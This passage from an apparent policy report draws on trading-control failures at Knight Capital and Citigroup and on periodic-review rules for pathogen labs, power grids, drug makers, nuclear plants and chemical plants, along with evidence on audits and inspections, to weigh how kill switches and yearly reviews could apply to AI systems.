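A kill function that only cancelled unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, since the router was completing millions of trades and would have kept sending orders. Knight needed to disconnect the router, or to have a limit like the one in RTS 6 that disables a system after too many repetitions. One of its trading groups already had a similar control, which automatically shut down certain strategies that passed their profit-and-loss limits. The SEC concluded that simply double-checking the installation could have prevented the accident, as could a procedure that treated the e-mails as warnings. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

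### What Knight's reviews missed

Knight had carried out the reviews that the rule required, but not well. Its initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Neither that assessment nor the later periodic reviews considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to record that it existed. The written description of the firm's controls left out whole trading desks, so reviewers spent much of their time correcting it.

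Knight also responded too narrowly to an earlier accident. In October 2011 one of its desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

In March 2012, less than five months before the disaster, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements. The certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The chief executive did not notice the difference, which the SEC attributed to a drafting error. Correct wording would not have stopped the router, because everyone who signed believed that the firm complied.

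Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what it had already lost in the accident. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, trading controls and incident response plans.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading firm had many more automatic controls. On a British bank holiday, a trader there wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The trader checked the box that should have shown the true value, but a data feed had failed. The system multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was close enough to what the trader expected.

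The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) follows the order through the firm's systems. At 08:56 a pop-up showed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override. Blocks that nobody on the desk could override stopped $248 billion of the basket, and the rest went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day. Other controls then suspended orders worth $163 billion.

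The trader noticed something wrong at 09:07 and cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10:30, "after several attempts". By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales, so a kill switch used at 09:07 would have been too late to prevent the fall. It is also worrying that cancelling took several attempts, because the firm was required to be able to cancel its orders immediately. However, the trader may have been using an ordinary cancel command rather than the firm's kill function.

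Human monitoring did almost nothing to limit the sales. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts. Its staff called other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate control team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later. The automatic blocks and the slow pace of the selling algorithm kept the sales to about 0.3 percent of the mistaken basket.

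Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, fined it £33.9 million. The Authority's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that Citigroup's reviews had found many of the weaknesses. In 2018 internal auditors warned that unresolved problems in electronic trading could leave the firm unable to properly monitor when its kill switch was activated. In March 2021 a self-assessment requested by the regulator found weaknesses in all 11 areas it covered and led to 59 planned fixes. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors had found, but others were still unresolved when the trader made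 the mistake.

The most important missing control was a block on baskets above a set total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. London added one 11 days after the accident, so technical difficulty hardly explains the delay. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in the pandemic turmoil of March 2020, and nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The firm reviewed the limits on a set of required controls each year, but outside reviewers later found that the 2021 review had missed an incorrectly recorded limit and that the inventory of controls was incomplete.

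### What supervisors have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined the latest self-assessments and validation reports of ten firms that trade with their own money. Their quality had improved since a similar review in 2018, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. But the level of detail varied widely, and some firms skipped parts of RTS 6, such as outsourced technology and compliance staff training. The FCA found outdated policies at some firms and wanted them to fix known deficiencies faster. Some compliance teams knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the people who ran them.

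Some firms had asked outside auditors to check their self-assessments. The auditors often made further recommendations, which the firms then tracked. The FCA called this good practice, though RTS 6 does not require it. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom-of-information request, reports that the regulator had used attestations, or formal assurances, with two firms to make sure they improved.

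The FCA's published findings are good evidence about how firms review themselves, but they do not mention kill functions, so they provide no evidence about whether those functions work. A sample of ten is also too small to show how common each weakness is across the industry.

National regulators have applied the EU rules unevenly. ESMA (2026) reported differences in how they supervised pre-trade controls, governance, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. Its briefing drew on a 2024 joint inspection exercise that followed the crash of May 2022. In the United States, FINRA's *Market Access* still lists insufficient controls among the faults examiners find. Thorough yearly reviews are evidently still not routine everywhere, despite years of legal duties.

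### How far the comparison holds for AI

A trading firm can cancel an order until somebody accepts it. After that the trade usually stands, and Knight got its trades cancelled in only six of 154 stocks. Work that an AI agent has already handed on is just as hard to recall. Deployers could hold an agent's riskier actions, such as large payments, for a few minutes before they take effect, so that people could still cancel them like unexecuted orders. This would make the agent slower.

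Trading losses are also easy to count, so a firm can set a limit in dollars and let a computer enforce it. Many harms from AI, such as bad medical advice or stolen passwords, can't be totaled as they happen, so it is more practical to count an agent's actions. If an agent normally deletes about 20 files a day, its deployer could suspend it after 200 until a named employee had looked at what it was doing. This copies the RTS 6 limit on repeated executions and would probably catch a runaway agent sooner than a human monitor would, though it would miss an agent that did serious damage with a single action.

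Stopping a trading program endangers nobody's life, although it may leave the firm with shares that are losing value and make it harder for other traders to buy and sell. Stopping an AI service that drafts advertisements doesn't endanger lives either. But immediately stopping one that sorts emergency patients or balances a power grid could do more harm than the fault that prompted it. For those uses, the rule that a firm must be able to shut down in an orderly way is a better model than the kill function.

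Exchanges can also stop bad orders, and a companion EU regulation requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders themselves. They also notice problems that firms miss. In May 2021 a software bug at Citigroup switched off a check for duplicate orders, along with the alerts that would have revealed the problem. The firm sent about 600 orders a second for a single share. An exchange discovered this at 14:27, but Citigroup didn't stop the orders until 14:45, after it had generated more than a million.

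AI services have no equivalent checkpoint that all their work must pass through. A bank can refuse an agent's payment, and a cloud company can shut down a customer's machines, but each sees only part of what the agent does. When a developer runs a model in its own data centre, there may be no outsider able to stop it. H.R. 9917 would not create an outside checkpoint, because it relies on the company to carry out emergency orders.

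The duty to trace every order to an algorithm and a person would transfer well to AI. Microsoft's proposal to give each AI agent its own identity and accountable owner would serve the same purpose.

The yearly review would be even easier to copy, because it requires a report with a named author, an internal audit and senior approval, none of which depends on what the software does. A legislator who borrowed it for AI should add two things that RTS 6 lacks. The first is a deadline for repairing the faults found in the review, since Citigroup knew about weaknesses that it had not yet repaired. The second is an explicit duty to consider what happens if each control fails, since Knight never considered a failure of its router.

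## How annual reviews work in other regulated technologies

Businesses outside finance must also review their own safety arrangements on a schedule. Every year, American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens must review their plans, and drug makers must evaluate each of their products. Power companies must test their plans for a cyberattack at least once every 15 months. Reactor operators must evaluate their maintenance at least once per refuelling cycle, and chemical plants must renew their hazard analyses every five years. These rules, all in force, vary so much that "annual review" in an AI bill could mean anything from one signature to months of engineering work.

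### The parts of a review

A review starts with evidence from the period since the last one. Suppose a hospital has a plan for assigning beds by hand if its AI system stops. The reviewer would look at failures during the year, the results of drills, and changes to the software or the staff. The reviewer should also check what other hospitals have learned about the same software, which is easy to forget because nothing inside the hospital prompts anyone to look.

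The people who run a system know it best, but they may not want to find fault with their own work. Outside reviewers are more independent but take longer to understand the system. Most of the rules below let the organisation choose who does the review.

The reviewer then decides whether to keep the plan or change it, and records why. Some regulators also require a senior manager's signature or a copy of the plan. If companies must file their reviews, the regulator can tell when one is missing. Otherwise it has to send inspectors to find out, and a company it doesn't inspect can skip its review without penalty.

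Reviewers check whether the plan still suits the system, while auditors check whether staff follow it, although one exercise can cover both. Staff can follow a plan exactly and still reach nobody if the engineer it tells them to call has retired.

### Dangerous pathogens

The United States keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories must register before holding them. Each laboratory writes a biosafety plan for containing the agents, a security plan for preventing theft, and an incident-response plan.

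Section 73.14 of the rules (*Incident response* in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires the response plan to cover theft, loss or release of an agent, breaches of information systems, and emergencies such as storms, bomb threats and power cuts. The plan must also set out who has authority over whom and how staff will work with local emergency services. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, must also plan for a failure of the intrusion alarm, whereas Knight Capital's reviewers never considered a failure of their router.

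The laboratory must review the plan every year and hold a drill or exercise at least as often. It must also review the plan after every drill and every incident. For each drill, the laboratory must record how the drill tested the plan, what problems it revealed, how they were addressed, and which registered staff took part. eCFR's *Biosafety* has the same wording for the biosafety plan.

The pathogen rule's requirements are very close to the yearly review and testing that Montana's introduced bill would have required of deployers. The rule also covers matters that the Montana clause left open, including how often to test, what to do after an incident and what to record. It does not specify how realistic a drill must be, though a laboratory would learn more by switching off a freezer than by discussing a freezer failure around a table.

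Each laboratory appoints a "responsible official", who must make sure somebody inspects every registered room once a year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2019) adds that the inspection should cover whether the response plan is still appropriate and whether the laboratory could fully carry it out. The laboratory must correct any deficiencies and document the corrections. The inspection combines a review with an audit, but the official responsible for it works for the laboratory.

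As the outside check, government inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant records, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections*. The laboratory submits its current plan when it registers, when it renews its registration (at least every three years), and whenever the government asks, but it does not file its yearly review. CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations* lists civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. The government can also suspend or revoke the registration, without which the laboratory may not hold the agents. Montana could not have threatened AI deployers with this, because it does not license them.

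### Power grids

NERC, the standards body for the North American grid, requires a designated senior manager at each company to approve its cybersecurity policies at least once every 15 calendar months under its critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards. A company with control systems that could seriously affect the grid must also test its incident-response plan at least that often. It can do so by responding to a real reportable incident, holding a paper drill or tabletop discussion, or running an operational exercise. *Cyber Security Incident Response Testing*, Kitchens's presentation for the organisation that audits Texas power companies, quotes these three options from the current standard, CIP-008-6.

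NERC's revised standard, *CIP-008-7*, keeps the 15-month interval. It is one of eleven that federal regulators approved in March 2026 to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several simulated computers. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the revisions take effect on 1 April 2028.

Within 90 days of a test or a reportable incident, the company must record what it learned, or record that it learned nothing. It must update the plan accordingly and tell everyone who has a role in the plan about the changes. A 60-day deadline applies when staff, responsibilities or technology change in a way that affects the plan. If the engineer who can isolate the control room leaves on 1 March, the company must name a replacement in the plan by 30 April. Neither the pathogen rule nor the EU's trading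 rule sets such deadlines. The deadlines apply only to the written plan, so a company could update it on time and take much longer to repair a faulty switch.

NERC puts examples of acceptable evidence beside each requirement:

| What the company must do | Evidence it can show |
|---|---|
| Test the plan | Dated report on lessons learned; notes and logs from the test |
| Record departures from the plan | Incident reports and follow-up documents |
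| Update the plan | Dated revision that shows the changes |
| Tell the people involved | Emails, postal records or sign-in sheets from training |

The company must keep this evidence for three calendar years. Regional organisations audit companies on NERC's behalf. They audit those that operate transmission systems at least every three years, and many others less often. If more than three years have passed since a company's last audit, auditors may ask for other evidence that it complied for the whole period.

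NERC rates the severity of a missed test as "lower" if the test is up to one month late, "moderate" in the second month, "high" in the third, and "severe" after 18 months without a test. This gives a company that has missed the deadline a reason to test soon. NERC combines the severity with a rating of how much the requirement matters to the grid, which is "lower" for response plans. The maximum fine is more than $1 million a day for each violation, but a late drill by itself would cost far less. In 2019 a group of utilities agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the security standards, most of them unrelated to drills.

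Dated paperwork is easy to audit, but it is weak evidence that the plan works, since a sign-in sheet only proves attendance. The standard for recovery plans, which explain how to rebuild damaged control systems, partly addresses this. These plans also need a test every 15 months, as myctrl.tools' *CIP-009-6 2.1* shows, and that test can be a paper drill. But for the systems that matter most, the company must also run an operational exercise every 36 months in an environment that represents the real one. The paper drill finds errors such as outdated telephone numbers, and the operational exercise can find backups that don't load.

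NERC chose 15 months for practical reasons. Earlier standards required some of these tasks "annually", which a company could interpret as once per calendar year. It could then test in January 2010 and not again until December 2011, almost two years later. Under a strict 12-month limit, a cautious company tests a few weeks early each time, so the date moves earlier every year. A 15-month limit lets the company aim for the same month each year and still have time to recover from a storm or a postponed meeting.

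### Medicines

A drug maker tests each batch before selling it, but batches can pass while the product slowly gets worse. Suppose a tablet may contain between 95 and 105 percent of the stated dose. In January the average batch contains 100 percent, and the figure then falls by 0.3 percentage points a month. After a year it is 96.4 percent. Every batch has passed, but at that rate the average will drop below the limit in about five more months. Someone has to compare the year's results to notice the decline.

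American drug makers must evaluate the quality standards of each drug at least once a year, in what the industry calls the annual product review. Section 211.180(e) of the manufacturing rules (eCFR) requires them to determine whether the drug's specifications, manufacturing or control procedures need to change. They must follow a written procedure and examine a representative number of batches, including ones they rejected. A manufacturer that looked only at the batches it sold would miss many of its problems. The review must also cover complaints, recalls, returned products and investigations into unexplained failures.

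The review mainly covers outcomes, while the pathogen and grid rules mainly cover plans. A hospital could use the same method to check whether an AI system's accuracy was slowly declining. The hospital would need a measure as clear as the dose in a tablet, which is easier to find for a system that reads X-rays than for one that gives advice.

Manufacturers do not send their annual reviews to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the agency can inspect the records to check how a company evaluates its products. It normally does not ask for internal audit reports, because managers who expected a regulator to read them might write less frankly. Legislators drafting a law on AI reviews would also have to decide which records regulators could inspect and which would stay private.

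The rule has no penalty of its own for a missed review. But American law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The FDA can send a public warning letter and ask a court to seize the product or stop the company from making it.

### Nuclear plants and the evaluation that changed before it began

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its maintenance rule, section 50.65, in July 1991. Operators must set performance goals for safety equipment, monitor the equipment and correct the problem when it misses a goal. The rule covers the equipment that shuts the reactor down and keeps it in a safe state afterwards.

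Operators must also periodically evaluate the goals, the monitoring and the preventive maintenance as a whole. The current eCFR text requires them to take account of experience elsewhere in the industry where practical. They must also balance preventing failures against keeping equipment available, because a pump taken apart for maintenance cannot provide cooling.

The 1991 version called for this evaluation at least once a year, but gave operators until July 1996 to comply. In June 1993 the NRC replaced "annually" with at least once per refuelling cycle, with no more than 24 months between evaluations, so no plant ever had to carry out the yearly evaluation.

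The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) explains the change. Reactors then shut down to refuel about every 15 to 18 months. Some equipment can be tested only during these outages, so a yearly evaluation could fall just before an outage provided the best evidence. Operators would also usually wait until after an outage to adjust their maintenance. The NRC also argued that a full cycle of data made trends easier to recognise. An industry group had suggested the change in February 1992 for much the same reasons.

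The argument about data is weaker than it looks, because an operator could review every year and examine the previous two years each time. Two years of data do make a problem easier to detect, though. Suppose a certain type of pump normally fails twice a year across a plant, and the rate then doubles. If the operator treats a count as a warning only when one that high would occur less than 5 percent of the time at the normal rate, a warning takes six failures in one year or nine in two. At the doubled rate, the chance of a warning is about 21 percent with one year of data and about 41 percent with two. The NRC's point about outages is more convincing, because a review can't use results from tests that haven't been done yet.

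The NRC received 17 comments, mainly from utilities, and all but one favoured the change. One critic wrote that the industry's suggestion had "mesmerized" the commission and that a longer interval might help hide improperly delayed maintenance. Another objection was that the change sent the wrong message about safety. The NRC replied that it had reached its own conclusions and that the duty to monitor equipment and correct problems remained unchanged. That answers much of the criticism, although a plant with poor monitoring would now take longer to discover it.

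Utilities also complained that a plant that refuelled every year would have to do twice as many evaluations as one on a 24-month cycle. One commenter wanted a simple two-year maximum instead, but the NRC refused because it wanted every evaluation to include the results of an outage. Utilities whose plants might run slightly longer than 24 months between outages objected to the 24-month limit. The NRC kept it so that utilities could not postpone an evaluation indefinitely during an extended shutdown.

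The NRC estimated that the change would cut the yearly burden per plant from about 460 staff hours to 310, assuming evaluations every 16 months on average. That saving seems too large. If one evaluation takes 460 hours, doing it every 16 months instead of every 12 averages 345 hours a year, which saves 115 hours rather than 150. The commission apparently subtracted a third because the interval had grown by a third.

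More recent rules for reactors licensed under part 53 simply require an evaluation at least every 24 months, without mentioning refuelling (CustomsMobile, *Maintenance, repair, and inspection programs*). This may be because some new designs refuel continuously or run for many years on one load of fuel. The NRC proposed a much broader overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists less routine reporting and record-keeping among the changes, but no new interval for the maintenance evaluation.

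### Ten-yearly reviews in Europe

The EU's nuclear safety directive, as amended in 2014 after the Fukushima accident, also requires operators to carry out a much larger safety review of each installation at least every ten years. Operators check that the plant still meets its design requirements and look for improvements in light of ageing, operating experience, recent research and new international standards.

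The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to ten-yearly reviews divides the work into 14 areas, from the condition of equipment to human factors and emergency planning. A maintenance evaluation compares a plant with its own goals, while the ten-yearly review also compares it with what engineers would consider safe in a plant designed today.

A safety review can lead to expensive work. In February 2021 the French regulator set conditions for 32 of the country's oldest reactors to run beyond 40 years, partly to bring their safety closer to that of the newest French design. The required work included measures to stop a melted core from burning through the base of the building. No operator could reassess a plant this thoroughly every year, and the rebuilding alone takes years.

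The United States has no equivalent duty. Instead, the NRC inspects plants continuously, imposes new requirements on existing plants when it thinks this is justified, and reviews ageing when an operator applies to extend its licence.

### Chemical plants

OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, adopted its main rule on hazardous chemicals in 1992. The rule, reproduced in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, is meant to prevent catastrophic releases of toxic or explosive substances and limit the harm they do. It sets different intervals for different tasks.

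The largest task is the process hazard analysis. A team works through the plant section by section and asks what could go wrong, for instance if a pipe blocked or a valve opened at the wrong moment. For a large plant, this can take weeks of meetings. At least every five years, a team must update the analysis and confirm that it still matches the plant. Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements and Expectations for PHA Revalidation* explains that the team needs someone who knows the method and someone with experience of that process. This makes sense because an expert in the method may not know about the plant's recurring faults, and operators may be too used to them to notice.

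The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, also with a five-year interval, for plants where an accident could harm people off site. The text in J. J. Keller's *Process hazard analysis* requires the owner to address the team's findings promptly, write a schedule for completing the work and tell the employees it affects. The owner chooses the dates, but an inspector can at least check whether they have been met.

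OSHA's rule also requires a compliance audit every three years. The employer must certify that it has checked whether it follows the rule, document its response to each finding, and keep the two most recent reports. At least one auditor must know the process, but none has to come from outside the company.

The employer must certify every year that its operating procedures are current and accurate. Those procedures must cover emergency shutdown, including the conditions that require it and the qualified operators responsible for carrying it out. A plant that renews its hazard analysis only every five years must therefore still confirm each year that its shutdown instructions are right. The certification does not require a drill, however, and a manager could sign it without inspecting the plant.

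OSHA's maximum fine in 2025 was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. For a large refinery, the cost of an accident is a much stronger reason than these fines to do the review properly.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Interval | Reviewer | Test duty | Filing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens, US | Yearly, and after every drill or incident | The laboratory, whose responsible official arranges yearly inspections | Yearly drill or exercise | Current plan at registration, at renewal or on request | Fines; suspension or loss of registration |
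| Power grids, North America | 15 months for policies and tests | The company; a senior manager approves policies | Paper drill, exercise or real incident every 15 months | None routine; evidence kept for auditors | Fines, partly based on how late the test is |
| Medicines, US | Yearly for each product | The manufacturer | None in the review; separate tests of each batch | None; inspectors may see the records | Warning letter, seizure or court order |
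| Nuclear maintenance, US | Each refuelling cycle, at most 24 months | The plant's operator | None in the evaluation; separate equipment tests | None routine; inspectors may see the records | Violation notice, fine or order |
| Nuclear safety, EU | At most ten years | The operator, under the regulator's supervision | Varies by country | Results go to the regulator | Varies; regulator can require changes or stop the reactor |
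| Chemical hazard analysis, US | Five years | A team with knowledge of the method and the process | None | None routine to OSHA | Fines |
| Chemical compliance audit, US | Three years | At least one person who knows the process | None | None routine to OSHA | Fines |

Most of these regimes rely on organisations to review themselves and on inspectors to check the records later. The regulator's power comes less from reading every review than from the penalties it can impose after finding a bad one. These can range from revoking a laboratory's right to work to fining a chemical plant less than the price of a new pump.

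The yearly reviews are also among the narrower ones. A laboratory reviews written plans and a drug maker reviews one product at a time, while reassessments of a whole plant happen every five or ten years. A bill that required a complete reassessment of an AI system every year would require more than nuclear regulators do, and companies might respond by copying last year's report.

### What determines the interval

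A simple calculation shows the main trade-off. Suppose a review costs *C* and takes place every *T* years. New flaws appear in the plan at a rate of *r* per year, and each one adds *h* to the expected yearly losses until a review finds it. If every review finds all the flaws, the average number waiting to be found is *rT*/2, and the total cost per year is:

*C / T + rhT / 2*

This is lowest when *T* = √(2*C* / *rh*). If a review costs $40,000 and two flaws appear each year, each adding $40,000 to expected yearly losses, the best interval is one year. If the review cost four times as much, the best interval would be two years. If flaws instead appeared four times as often, it would be six months.

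The formula fits the broad pattern. A response plan is cheap to check and goes out of date whenever somebody changes jobs, so a yearly review makes sense. A hazard analysis is expensive to renew and covers pipes that stay in place, so it can be reviewed less often. Because of the square root, a moderate error in the interval adds little to the total cost. In the first example, reviewing every two years instead of every year raises that cost by only a quarter, from $80,000 to $100,000 a year. The choice between 12 and 15 months therefore probably matters less than other parts of the rule.

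The formula omits some factors that affect the interval. The NRC chose the refuelling cycle because new evidence arrived then and operators could act on it. An AI deployer might similarly schedule its review after a major software release or the yearly shutdown of its plant. Drills also give people practice, so how quickly people forget may matter more than how quickly the plan goes out of date.

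Several regimes require action between scheduled reviews when something important changes. Chemical plants must assess the safety of most changes to a process before making them. A reactor operator needs the NRC's approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident analysed in the plant's safety report. Laboratories review their plans after an incident, and power companies are subject to the 60-day rule. If a power company replaces its control software every three months, the new software could make its response plan useless long before the next scheduled test. Shortening the test interval from 15 months to 12 would do little to prevent this, but the 60-day rule would require the company to update the plan after each such change.

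## Whether periodic reviews reduce harm

Rules that require companies to plan for risks or undergo inspections have reduced pollution and workplace injuries in several careful studies. None of these studies concerns AI, and none separates the effect of a yearly review from the effects of the planning, inspections and penalties that accompany it, but they still offer good clues about what makes a review useful. The 2017 spillway failure at California's Oroville Dam, after almost fifty years of inspections, shows that people can carry out reviews on schedule and learn almost nothing from them.

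### Regulating management

A government can limit pollution by telling a factory which filter to install or how much it may emit. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) examines an alternative in which the factory must study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, but chooses the measures itself. The paper draws on cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Requiring AI developers to review their risk-management policies every year is the same kind of regulation.

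The approach uses what managers know about their own plant, which is usually more than a regulator knows. But it is harder to enforce. An inspector can see whether a filter is there, whereas judging a plan means deciding whether the managers thought hard enough. Coglianese and Lazer point out that "good management" is ambiguous and that regulators need to step in at several stages of production.

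### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts's law, still in force, requires plans for using fewer of them but does not set emission limits. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the differences between states as a natural experiment, testing across just over 31,000 manufacturing plants whether toxic releases changed more at those that had to plan. Comparing changes made sense because a state with more heavy industry would have had more pollution with or without a law.

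Plants subject to the planning laws cut their total releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by using a less toxic solvent. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that an earlier presentation of Bennear's work put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants. The figure is hard to interpret without the plants' starting levels, because a cut of that size would be enormous for a small metal-plating shop but modest for a large refinery.

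The states did not adopt these laws at random. A state that passed one may also have been getting tougher on polluters in other ways, and comparing changes can't fully remove the effect of those other efforts.

The plants also reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used in large enough amounts. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year and a plant cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases drop to zero, although it is polluting almost as much as before. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the project that produced Bennear's study, estimated that such thresholds could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. That percentage can't be applied directly to Bennear's effect, because plants in other states had reporting thresholds too, but reported pollution is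 still an imperfect measure of actual pollution.

Another study of the state programmes, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, concluded that closer monitoring could either raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators could verify them. The same could be true of AI incident reports. A company that starts to review its systems properly may report more faults, and a legislator who looked only at the totals would think the review had made things worse.

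Any gains may also shrink over time, because a factory is likely to find the easiest savings when it writes its first plan, leaving fewer to find when it writes later ones.

Evidence on similar schemes is mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted formal environmental management systems because their customers insisted. These adopters reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than factories without such systems, but the survey found no significant difference in other areas. About 300 metal-finishing firms that joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 showed large improvements since 1992, but they had made many of them before the programme began.

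### Random safety inspections in California

Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had accidents, and injuries there would probably fall afterwards even without a visit, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* by studying inspections that California had assigned at random. They matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

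Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The larger fall in costs may mean that the inspections prevented some of the more serious injuries. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

This is strong evidence for inspections by officials who can impose fines, but weaker evidence for companies' own yearly reviews, because a manager who finds a missing guard rail can put off fixing it.

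A similar study of AI would be difficult, because serious failures are much rarer than workplace injuries. Suppose one deployer in 100 has a serious AI failure each year, and inspections reduce that rate by 9 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need the following number of deployer-years in each group:

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 + 0.0091) / (0.01 − 0.0091)² ≈ 185,000*

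With 409 deployers in each group, the study would have to run for about 450 years. Researchers would do better to compare an outcome they can observe more often, such as how long operators take to disconnect an AI system in unannounced drills. They would then have to assume that quicker disconnection in a drill means less harm in an emergency.

### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the audits were honest. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

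Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

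- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning;
- in the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned more.

| Measure | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants in the new system |
|---|---|---|
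| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely placed within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

At plants that chose their own auditor, the auditors reported that 93 percent of soot and dust readings were within the limit, but 59 percent were above it when measured again. Some audit firms worked under both the old system and the new one, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Each firm had the same staff and skills under both systems, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

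Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The regulator could cut off a plant's utilities, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial, so an honest report could cost a plant a lot of money.

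Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. They doubted that some would work alone. For example, a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomise its timing.

California's verification law, signed in 2026, lets companies pay their assessors as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Gujarat's experience suggests that this protection is too weak, because an auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient whatever the contract says. Assigning auditors, which the state agency has suggested but no law requires, would help. The state could also have a second team repeat a sample of the tests without notice. This would work well for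 the time a developer takes to stop a model, which two teams can measure in the same way, but less well for the quality of a risk-management policy, about which honest reviewers might disagree.

### How reviews at Oroville became a formality

Oroville, at 770 feet, is the tallest dam in the United States. On 7 February 2017, part of the concrete chute that carries surplus water down to the river broke apart while in use. Managers closed the gates to examine the damage and later limited how much water they released down the chute. The reservoir rose until it flowed over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below began to wash away, and about 188,000 people had to evacuate.

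The dam's owner, the California Department of Water Resources, had inspected it regularly, as had a state and a federal regulator. Reviews had taken place about every five years since 1973, and teams had met in 2004, 2009 and 2014 to work out how the dam might fail. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which investigated the accident, found that engineers had seen warning signs almost from the beginning. In 1969 the chute had cracked above its drains, and a report called the amount of water flowing from the drains "mystifying". Later inspectors repeatedly recorded the cracks and the flows but came to regard them as normal.

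Inspectors often looked at the chute only from the deck at the top, where they could see just its upper, flatter section. Walking down it more often would have shown them more of the cracking they already considered harmless. The Independent Forensic Team therefore thought more frequent inspections would probably not have uncovered the problem.

The five-yearly reviews were more substantial, but each concentrated on what had changed since the previous one. The investigators found that reviewers had copied descriptions from report to report. They found no record that anyone had ever examined the chute's design, construction and performance together in detail.

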